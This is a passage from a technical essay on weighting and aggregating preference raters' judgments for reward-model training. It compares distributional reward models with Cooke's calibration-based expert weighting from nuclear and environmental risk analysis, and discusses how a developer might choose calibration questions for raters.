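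The theoretical limit in that comparison assumes that a single function's vote is all or nothing, which makes the limit easier to beat than it sounds. In the care-home example, a function that always sided with the majority would have errors of 0.16, 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.107. But the Bradley–Terry model trained on all thirty labels predicts probabilities, each 18 percentage points off, so its average error is 0.032. The result therefore doesn't show that several functions predict splits better than one Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues count votes because the policy's behaviour depends largely on how a reward function orders the answers. They add that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

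### Sampling scores with a diffusion model

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a technique from image generation that lets the distribution take any shape. During training, the program adds random noise to a known score. A small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy score and a language model's representation of the prompt and answer, with squared error as the loss. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which for answer A could cluster around 5 and 1.

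The main version learned from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Another version learned from 273,000 pairs labeled only with a winner. The method adds noise to scores, which these pairs lacked, so the researchers gave each winner a score of 0.5 and each loser −0.5. They also added a Bradley–Terry term to the loss.

These invented scores can make raters appear to disagree when they don't. If a developer used the thirty care-home labels in this way, answer C would win 14 of its 20 comparisons. Its target would be 0.5 in those 14 and −0.5 in the other six, which would pull its distribution towards two peaks, even though all ten raters gave C a 4.

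The main version averaged 66.2 across standard benchmarks. Of two models trained on the same data, one that predicts a single score averaged 62.3 and one that predicts fixed quantiles averaged 64.1. A mean-and-variance model averaged 66.1, so allowing the predicted distribution to have several peaks added little accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also compared the sampled scores with raters' actual scores in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. This is the most direct test of whether a reward model has learned how raters disagree. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's predicted distribution was on average 0.80 points from the raters' distribution, measured by optimal transport, while a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer was 1.03 points away. The diffusion model also did better on correctness by this measure (0.85 compared with 1.02), but the baseline was slightly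 closer on two other measures of distance.

The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagreed. It did so for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two points or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But there were many false alarms. About 24% of the answers had both low and high ratings, so by these figures roughly 45% of all answers would have a distribution with several peaks, and only about a third of those would have polarised the raters.

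### How many raters a spread needs

All these models are trained or evaluated on the split of opinion among raters, which small panels measure poorly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a soft label as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share of people who prefer an answer and m is the number of raters. If the true share is 60%, the standard deviation is 24 percentage points with four raters, as in MultiPref, and 10 points with 25.

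Training can average out much of this noise over similar pairs, but in testing, a model that correctly identifies a contested pair scores lower if the pair's few raters happened to agree. This probably lowered the scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, though nobody knows by how much. Halpern and colleagues show that the same noise adds a fixed amount to the measured calibration error, so even a perfect set of reward functions would appear miscalibrated.

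Larger panels are feasible for a test set. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. It also collected ratings of single answers, and found that reward models' scores matched these ratings less closely where differences in quality were subtle or contested.

### Whether the same people dissent each time

Even a perfect distribution for every answer leaves out which raters hold which view. Suppose the ten raters also judge a frank verdict on whether to lend money to a brother, and again six give it a 5 and four give it a 1. The four may be the same people who disliked the frank verdict about the care home, so a policy that always gives frank verdicts would disappoint them twice and the other six never. Or they may be four different people, so that eight raters are each disappointed once and two never. In both cases the score distributions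 are the same, with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96 for each answer.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this objection to distributional preference learning. They say the objection doesn't matter when judging the risk of a single output, but does when judging whether a system's series of decisions was fair to each group.

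Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions. Their program starts with random candidates and puts the preference labels in a random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first label, then those that also agree with the next, and skips any label that none of the remaining candidates satisfies. It repeats this with new orders to select functions that satisfy different combinations of labels, then varies those functions slightly and starts again. They prove that the set of candidates such a search looks for includes the best policy for each group, assuming that raters never make mistakes.

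A set of complete reward functions can represent raters who repeatedly dissent, but labels without rater identities may not reveal whether such raters exist. In the two-prompt example, one set has a function with weight 0.6 that favours frankness on both prompts and a function with weight 0.4 that opposes it on both. Another set has a function with weight 0.2 that favours frankness on both prompts and two functions, each with weight 0.4, that favour it on only one prompt, a different one for each function. Both sets predict 60% support for frankness on each prompt, so both are perfectly calibrated. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise constructs groups of raters who have different rewards but produce identical votes.

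The correlation term in Zhang and colleagues' model does not solve this either. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) shows that when two scores can vary together, comparisons determine only the variance of the difference between them. A difference with a variance of 4 could come from two unrelated scores with a variance of 2 each, or from two scores with a variance of 4 each that tend to rise and fall together.

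A developer who stored a rater identifier with every label can check whether the four people who gave the care-home verdict a 1 also gave a 1 to the verdict about the brother.

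## How nuclear and environmental risk analysts weight experts by calibration

A rater identifier on every label also lets a developer give some raters more weight than others. Risk analysts have long done this with experts who estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how far radioactive dust would travel after a reactor accident. They also ask the experts calibration questions (or seed questions), whose answers they know or will soon learn. On the real questions, they give more weight to the answers of experts who do well on these.

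Krinitzsky's *Earthquake Probability in Engineering* describes a 1975 test that shows why a plain average may not be enough. Seven experts with full laboratory and field data estimated how far a clay layer in an embankment would settle. The true figure was 0.66 inches, and two experts came very close, but the average was 2.75 inches. The experts also estimated how much height the embankment could gain before it failed. This time the average, 15.8 feet, was closer to the true 18.7 feet than any single estimate. The experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since only 2 of the 14 ranges they gave contained the true value, when about half should have.

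Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method for such cases in the late 1980s. It is called the classical model because its main score comes from classical hypothesis testing.

### Scoring statistical accuracy

For each unknown quantity, an expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These are the numbers that the expert believes the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They create four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

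Calibration questions use the same format as the questions of interest and come from the expert's own field. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's field.

The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval. If N is the number of calibration questions, pᵢ the expected share for interval i and sᵢ the actual share, the mismatch is

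r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. The statistical accuracy score is the p-value of this mismatch, the probability that an expert whose quantiles were exactly right would show a mismatch of r or more by chance:

accuracy = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ r)

Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
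|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch r | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

For the first expert, r = 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten results. The second expert's intervals were much too narrow. They should have held nine of the ten true values, but six fell outside them.

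The score does not measure how far an estimate was from the truth. The second expert's medians might all have been closer to the true values than the first expert's, and wider intervals alone would have given the second expert a good score. But the score does fall when errors all run in one direction. If all ten true values fell inside an expert's 90% ranges but above the medians, that expert would score only 0.001.

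### Scoring informativeness

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving intervals too wide to be useful. The second score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, then extends it by a set percentage, usually 10%, at each end. The background measure is a flat distribution over this range, on a logarithmic scale if the quantity can vary by orders of magnitude.

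The analyst also spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. With a flat background, the information score for one question is then

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The expert's overall score is the average over the questions. It doesn't depend on the true answers, except where one of them stretches the range.

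### Turning the scores into weights

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that accuracy reaches a cutoff α:

weight = accuracy × information, if accuracy ≥ α

weight = 0, if accuracy < α

Accuracy dominates this product because it can vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, whereas information usually varies by a small factor. If the second expert in the example has an information score of 2 and the first has a score of 1, the second's weight is 0.0036 and the first's is 0.83, which is 99.6% of the total. The second expert would have to be about 460 times as informative as the first to get equal weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, the second expert would get no weight.

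The pooled distribution for each quantity is a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

pooled density = Σ (weight × expert's density) / Σ weights

The analyst can try different cutoffs, score this pool on the calibration questions at each one as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives the pool the highest product of accuracy and information. A variant called item weights uses an expert's information score on each question instead of the average, so experts count for less on questions where they give wide intervals.

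Cooke and Goossens found that the weights that gave the pool the best score often bore little relation to how well each expert had done, so they did not use them. They also wanted experts to have no reason to misreport. Under the cutoff rule, experts who answer many questions can maximize their expected weight only by stating what they actually believe.

The rule sometimes lowers the pool's performance. In a study of property investment, the three portfolio managers had accuracy scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. A pool of the first and third would have scored higher than the first alone. But any cutoff low enough to include the third manager would also include the second, so the first received all the weight.

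Averaging experts' quantiles is easier and more common than averaging their distributions, but it gives a different result. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging the distributions gives each expert's distribution half the total probability.

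### Fallout, carp and ice sheets

In the 1990s the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran a joint series of expert panels on the consequences of a reactor accident. One panel estimated how radioactive material would disperse in the air, another how fast it would settle on dry surfaces and a third how it would move through soil. The organisers chose the panels with equal weights in mind, so that different groups would contribute equally to the result. Cooke and Goossens later compared equal weights with weights based on each expert's performance.

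*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports the same types of score for environmental studies, including one on whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie and one on ice sheets. Each cell below lists statistical accuracy, then information. The "best expert" is the one with the highest product of the two.

| Panel | Experts | Calibration questions | Performance weights | Equal weights | Best expert |
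|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion in air | 8 | 23 | 0.90; 1.09 | 0.15; 0.86 | 0.13; 1.24 |
| Settling on dry surfaces | 8 | 14 | 0.52; 1.34 | 0.001; 1.18 | 0.52; 1.34 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001; 1.02 | 0.0001; 0.97 | 0.0001; 2.38 |
| Carp in Lake Erie | 11 | 15 | 0.76; 0.86 | 0.31; 0.29 | 0.53; 1.29 |
| Ice sheets | 10 | 11 | 0.40; 1.55 | 0.49; 0.52 | 0.40; 1.55 |

The method did best on the dispersion panel. The weighted pool was far more accurate than the best expert because the experts' errors partly offset each other. It was also more informative than the equal-weight pool.

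In the dry-surface panel, one expert received all the weight. The equal-weight pool scored only 0.001 because 13 of the 14 true values lay above its median. Equal weighting cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares, but performance weighting can if at least one expert avoids it. In the soil panel, no expert avoided it, and no set of weights helped. Cooke and Goossens attribute this to a small panel and bad luck.

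For carp, the weighted pool was more accurate than the equal-weight pool and about three times as informative. For ice sheets, equal weights were slightly more accurate, and performance weighting scored higher overall only because the single expert it selected was three times as informative.

### Results on questions that did not set the weights

Between 2006 and March 2015, analysts used the classical model in 33 studies involving 320 experts. Of these experts, 227 had an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, conclude that fewer than a third were statistically accurate and that analysts therefore need to check experts' judgments against data.

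Performance weights had a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and on average this product was 3.4 times as high. But these scores come from the same calibration questions that set the weights, which favours the weighted pool. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The answers to the real questions rarely become known, so researchers usually set aside some of the calibration questions for testing.

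Robert Clemen first made this objection in 2008, as Colson and Cooke recount. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the pooled judgment on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights when they extended the test to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

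Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts predicting a series of coin tosses, one who gives heads a probability of 0.8 and one who gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their pool gives each side a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail to test the pool on it, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives tails a probability of 4/5 × 0.2 + 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the pool therefore gives the results a probability about 90 times lower than it would with equal weights.

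The bias exists because a single answer can change the weights so much, and this sensitivity is also a weakness of the weights. Colson and Cooke say that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

They prefer to set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions, test the pool on the other 20% and average the results over every possible split. By this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand. On average, the weighted pool scored 1.4 times as high as the equal-weight pool, down from 3.4 times. The ratio ranged from 7.5 in one study to less than half in another. It was 2.0 for carp, but for ice sheets the weighted pool scored 12% lower.

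Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42. The equal-weight pools were more accurate on the questions set aside, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. The performance-weighted pools scored higher overall because they were more informative, often by about a factor of two. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

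The test's design may favour that exchange. In a study with ten calibration questions, each test uses only two, so accuracy can take just five values, from 0.94 down to 0.007. Such a short test may therefore penalise an overconfident pool less than a longer test would, while still giving it full credit for its narrow intervals. A decision-maker who worries most about surprises might reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool.

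### Errors in the central estimate

The out-of-sample tests still score pools by the product of accuracy and information, which also sets the weights. The distance between a pool's estimate and the true value is a separate check, because it isn't used to set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues made 75 million predictions from different splits of the calibration questions in earlier studies. Colson and Cooke report that the weighted pool's median was closer to the true value than the equal-weight pool's median in 74% of these predictions. The predictions all come from the same 62 studies and reuse the same answers many times, so they provide less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

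Cooke and colleagues made a similar comparison with 570 predictions from the newer studies. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had errors 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool. The researchers describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of 39%.

By these figures, the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 1.13 times as large as the weighted pool's. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and averaging them, which requires no calibration questions. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. The comparison between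 the two pools also appears to use weights set on the same questions, so weighting may add less on new ones.

In the property study, unusually, the true values became known after a year. Over all 31 quantities with known values, the weighted pool had an accuracy score of 0.82 and the equal-weight pool 0.005. But Cooke and Goossens note that the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values. Which pool was better therefore depends on whether the investors wanted a best guess or a reliable range.

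### Skill or luck

Performance weights are useful only if experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the real ones. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring much benefit, because valid and reliable measures of expertise are hard to construct. Kevin Wilson raised the concern that an expert's score might reflect circumstances on the day more than lasting ability.

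Cooke and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences between experts. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the panel members' answers to each calibration question 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with a random mixture of real experts' answers. If real experts differed only by luck, about 2.5 of the 49 original panels would have an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, but 20 did. They estimate that chance might explain the differences in about one study in five.

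This is strong evidence that some experts consistently do better than others on calibration questions, but weaker evidence that they do better on the real questions. An expert would look consistently poor in this test if they were tired throughout the session or knew little about the subjects the analyst had chosen. In an early study of space debris, the calibration questions concerned yearly counts of debris particles, but the experts turned out to have no year-by-year knowledge of them. Cooke and Goossens judge that choice of questions unsuccessful.

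Using a p-value as a weight can also give equally good experts different weights. Cooke and colleagues point out that if an expert's quantiles are exactly right, the accuracy score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two perfect experts could therefore score 0.8 and 0.2 by luck, and the first would get four times the weight. A ratio at least that large would arise between two such experts about one time in four. The score is much more useful for identifying very poor experts than for ranking good ones.

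The cutoff can magnify these swings. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% of the total, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but cannot validate the weights in a particular study.

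Cooke co-wrote all the main papers behind this record, so tests by others are valuable. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied the classical model to 58 experts' predictions about 13 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They conclude that performance weights can improve the pooled judgments but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They think calibration questions are useful mainly for showing which pool best represents the uncertainty, even if it is the equal-weight one.

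The method is also labor-intensive. Cooke and Goossens say that most studies took one to three person-months, partly because analysts had to develop the calibration questions. They see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting pool is acceptably accurate.

### Representing the whole field in earthquake studies

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, each used panels of experts to estimate how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The National Research Council notes that the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but that Livermore's average hazard estimates were consistently higher.

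According to Krinitzsky, a fierce critic of the Livermore study, Livermore paired each of 5 experts on ground motion (how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake) with each of 11 experts on where earthquakes start. Running 50 simulations per pair produced 2,750 hazard curves for a typical site. One of the 11 experts ended up treating the whole eastern United States as a single zone, in which the largest earthquake could strike anywhere. Krinitzsky calls this zoning a failure of judgment, but Livermore kept it in the pool.

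One ground-motion expert, Expert 5, affected the Livermore results so much that analysts reported them both with and without that expert. *Some Observed Differences and Consistencies* (1992), from the US Department of Energy (DOE), compared both versions with EPRI's results. It measured uncertainty as the ratio of a high estimate (the 85th percentile) to the median, which differed greatly among the three sets of results. The comparison concentrated on the version without Expert 5. Even then, for moderate shaking, Livermore's ratio was 7 to 9 and EPRI's was 3 to 4.5, so Expert 5 did not account for the whole disagreement. A DOE working group decided against using either study's average hazard curve for the department's own standard.

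One outlying expert can dominate an average, especially when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose four of five experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it, although the median is still 1 in 100,000.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) drew up a new procedure in the mid-1990s. The NRC, the energy department and EPRI sponsored the work. According to the NRC, the SSHAC guidelines define four levels of study of increasing complexity and cost. In the more elaborate studies, the experts discuss each other's evidence at length before they give their estimates. They state their own views, then estimate what the whole community of experts would conclude with the same information. A facilitator combines the results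 and takes responsibility for them.

SSHAC wants the final distribution to represent the informed scientific community, of which the panel is a small sample. Experts normally get equal weight. The committee discussed an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5. But if only one specialist in a hundred would support it, SSHAC's guidance allows a weight of 1/100. The facilitator asks whether the view is representative and does not have to decide whether it is correct.

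Cooke and Goossens call this aim a census of expert opinion. They distinguish it from political consensus, which weights experts according to the interest groups they represent, and from rational consensus, which is the aim of the classical model. Rational consensus requires the parties to agree on a method before they know its result, and the method must test experts against data.

### What becomes of a lone dissenter

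The two approaches can treat the same dissenter in opposite ways. The table shows the dissenter's share of the total weight when one of ten experts disagrees with the other nine. All ten are equally informative, and each has an accuracy score of 0.83 or 0.0018, as in the worked example.

| Pooling rule | Dissenter scores 0.83, the others 0.0018 | Dissenter scores 0.0018, the others 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
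| Equal weights | 10% | 10% |
| Performance weights without a cutoff | 98% | 0.02% |
| Performance weights with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| SSHAC, if 1 in 100 specialists shares the view | 1% | 1% |

SSHAC's rule weights each view by its support in the field. Performance weights ignore that support, so on a panel of ten, one dissenter with a good record can outweigh the other nine experts. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens collected, a single expert received all the weight. In a study of volcanic risk, one expert out of 45 received all the weight based on ten calibration questions.

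A dissenter with a poor calibration record gets zero weight in the pooled result. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that zero weight does not mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed what the unweighted expert knows. This is plausible when experts share most of their knowledge and differ mainly in how well they judge their own uncertainty, but it does not hold for a dissenter who knows something the others have missed. That expert might be right about the main question and still get no weight because their intervals on the calibration questions were too narrow.

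All of this requires questions that have true answers and bear on the matter in dispute. Cooke and Goossens say that if an analyst can't find any, rational consensus is impossible and the analyst should settle for one of the other two aims. Weighting the ten care-home raters by their record requires such questions too.

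## Choosing calibration questions for preference raters

Performance weights depend on questions with known answers, which contested questions don't have. No later measurement will show whether the frank verdict about the care home was better than the answer that set out both sides. To weight raters by performance, a developer must score them on other questions and assume that those who do well deserve more say on the contested ones. Which raters get more weight depends on the questions the developer picks.

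### What weights do to the care-home answers

Suppose the six raters who like answer A, the frank verdict, hold a share w of the total weight. The weighted mean ratings are then

A: 5w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 4w

B: 2w + 3 × (1 − w) = 3 − w

C: 4

| Weight held by the six | A: frank verdict | B: declines to judge | C: both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 60% (equal weights) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
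| 75% | 4.0 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

If the calibration questions favour the six and give them 80% of the weight, A's mean rises to 4.2 and passes C's 4.0. The two means cross at 75%, when each of the six counts twice as much as each of the four. That ratio is small for Cooke's method, in which luck alone can give one of two equally good experts four times the other's weight.

If the calibration questions instead favour the four raters, and they hold 80% of the weight, A's score falls to 1.8, below B's. C stays first because every rater gave it a 4.

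Other pooling rules change their rankings at different weights. In a weighted majority vote, A wins both its pairs and ranks first when the six raters hold more than half the weight, but ranks last when the four hold more than half. A single score trained on weighted labels ranks A above C when the six hold more than two thirds of the weight.

### Factual questions

Factual questions are the closest match to Cooke's. For the care-home prompt, a developer could ask raters what share of new residents move back home within a year and look up the answer. These questions measure what raters know and how well they judge the limits of their knowledge.

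Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this with language models in place of experts. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and gave a probability for each option. One fifth of the questions in each subject served as calibration questions. A model's weight in a subject is proportional to

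exp(average log of the probability it gave to the right answer)

The weight is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that always assigns the right answer a probability of 80% gets twice the weight of one that always assigns it 40%. If the six care-home raters scored like the first model and the four like the second, A would tie with C.

Zheng and Zhang call the method Cooke weighting, but unlike Cooke's original, it has no significance test, no separate score for informativeness and no cutoff. It also gives each expert a different weight in each subject. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

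| Panel and benchmark | Majority vote | Log-score weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.27 | 94.27 | 93.50 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.22 | 87.78 | 87.97 |
| Three frontier models, MMLU | 94.19 | 94.04 | 93.75 |
| Three frontier models, MMLU-Pro | 86.99 | 88.03 | 87.77 |

Weighting helped when the panel included weaker models. It made almost no difference on MMLU among the three frontier models, which Zheng and Zhang treat as about equally strong, although one of them, GPT-5.4, was about eight points less accurate on MMLU than the other two. Using the best model alone would have produced much of the gain seen on the panel with weaker models.

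On MMLU-Pro with the mixed panel, accuracy also rose with the number of calibration questions, from 85.85% with five per subject to 87.42% with fifty. With five per subject, giving each model a single weight across all subjects worked better than giving it separate weights for each, with 86.52% accuracy. A developer who wants separate weights for medical, legal and family questions would therefore need dozens of calibration questions for each.

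These benchmarks have an answer key, so giving more weight to models that know more answers is almost guaranteed to raise the score. The same reasoning doesn't apply to contested judgments, which have no key. Knowing how many residents return home may make someone a better judge of whether answer A is accurate, but it doesn't justify giving more weight to their view of what a chatbot ought to say.

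Factual questions would help a minority whose members know the subject, such as the few raters who have worked in care homes. The same questions would hurt raters who have less schooling or are working in a second language, even when those raters' values are as settled as anyone else's.

### Items the developer has already decided

A developer can also write the answer key itself, by deciding which answer its policy favours on each item and checking whether raters agree. OpenAI did something close to this when it hired raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both tasks, a writing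 test, and a question about which groups' sensitive speech the candidate could recognise.

This screening gave rejected candidates' judgments a weight of zero. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, reports that about 40 contractors remained. Of these, 53% were based in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no such information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

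Researchers are an unreliable standard for such a test because they disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, while researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, so a typical researcher would have missed a 75% cutoff on that task. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. The team also tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, but this did not help.

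Checking raters against a policy makes sense if their job is to apply that policy. If they are supposed to contribute their own values, the check is circular, because it gives more weight to raters who already agree with the developer. Suppose the developer's policy is that a chatbot should answer direct questions directly. The six care-home raters will match the key and gain weight, and A will win. If the policy is that a chatbot should not judge families, the four will gain weight. In both cases the raters will appear to have decided the question, although the developer decided it by choosing the policy.

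Some weighting formulas do worse than ignore such dissenters. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of AI judges on four benchmarks with an answer key. The probabilities were more accurate when Li kept every judge and calibrated the result than when only the five most accurate judges stayed in. Even a judge who is usually wrong is useful, because the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

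log(p / (1 − p))

which is negative when p is below one half. A judge who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, and the formula reverses that judge's votes. This is sensible when the key records facts. But suppose the key records a policy of frankness, and the six match it 70% of the time and the four 30%. On the pair A against C, the formula turns the four votes for C into votes for A, and the pooled result shows unanimous support for A. A developer who uses weights of this form should set negative ones to zero.

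One approach is to use only items on which almost everyone agrees. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that calibration questions for preference raters should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They use an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, and suggest having experts check the selection. For the 10% of pairs where the model's confidence was highest, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets tested. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred such questions, since raters can learn to spot a small set.

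Researchers tested the idea on 90 raters recruited online. Some saw golden questions of this kind, and others saw items with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every golden question right were also more accurate on the remaining items than raters who missed one, and this gap was wider than the gap between raters who passed and failed the instructed items. But accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels, so a careful rater with unusual views would count as inaccurate.

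Liu and colleagues propose using the results to pay bonuses, not to set pooling weights. Their experiment used human preference labels, but it doesn't show whether weighting those labels would produce a better reward model. The experiments by Zheng and Zhang and by Li do test weights, but they used AI systems and questions with an answer key.

Golden questions mainly detect inattention, and they are easy to produce because the developer can draw them from data it already has. They do little harm to a minority whose views differ only on contested items, since the selection leaves those items out. But a minority that also differs on the "obvious" items, perhaps because the reward model learned from another culture's labels, would look careless.

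### Repeated items

Self-consistency needs no answer key, because the rater's own earlier label takes its place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, all of whom also worked on the golden-question paper, compare this check with having an expert review a rater's labels. In their model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is

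(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), p is the share of careful raters who would prefer one answer, and q is the chance that the expert would. On a contested pair with p and q both at 60%, c is only 0.04. A perfectly careful rater would then agree with the expert 52% of the time, and a rater who flips coins 50% of the time. Telling them apart takes a great many items. For three public preference datasets, the researchers estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items per rater, which is hard to afford if each rater labels 1,000 a week.

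With repeated items, the chance that the two labels match is

(1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

where δ measures how often careful raters waver. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater matches 95% of the time and a coin-flipper still 50%, however divided other people are. For contested items this is a much better test of care.

It works less well if careful people waver a lot. In the small study of repeated comparisons described earlier, participants matched their own choices 68% of the time, which makes η(1 − δ) equal to 0.36. That value is equally consistent with participants being careful on about a third of the items and never wavering, and with their being careful on all of them and wavering often.

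The ten care-home raters all repeated their scores, so this check would give them equal weights and leave their dispute unresolved. Like any consistency filter, it penalizes ambivalent raters. A developer can reasonably use it to remove raters whose answers are no more consistent than coin flips. Weighting raters by consistency is harder to defend, because being twice as consistent doesn't make a rater's values matter twice as much.

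### Forecasts of votes and consequences

A developer can create questions with known answers about contested items by asking raters to predict how other people will vote. Before training, it sets aside some pairs of answers, collects labels on them from a separate panel, and asks its raters what share of that panel preferred each answer. These questions have the same subject and format as the items that matter, unlike trivia or golden questions. The main cost is the panel. Even 25 members give only a rough measure of the split, so the developer also needs many pairs.

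These forecasts measure how well raters know other people's opinions. That can help a minority, since people who are often outvoted may have a better sense of the split than people who assume everyone agrees with them. Suppose the panel prefers A to C by 60% to 40%, and each of the six predicted 90% while each of the four predicted 65%. By the log score, averaged over the panel's votes, each of the four would get 1.36 times the weight of each of the six. The six would then hold 52.5% of the weight instead of 60%.

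But the forecasts could just as easily favour the six, and in either case it isn't clear why good forecasters should have more influence over values. A pollster who predicts a referendum very well still has only one vote. Raters' forecasts are more useful for estimating the split when the developer cannot afford a large panel.

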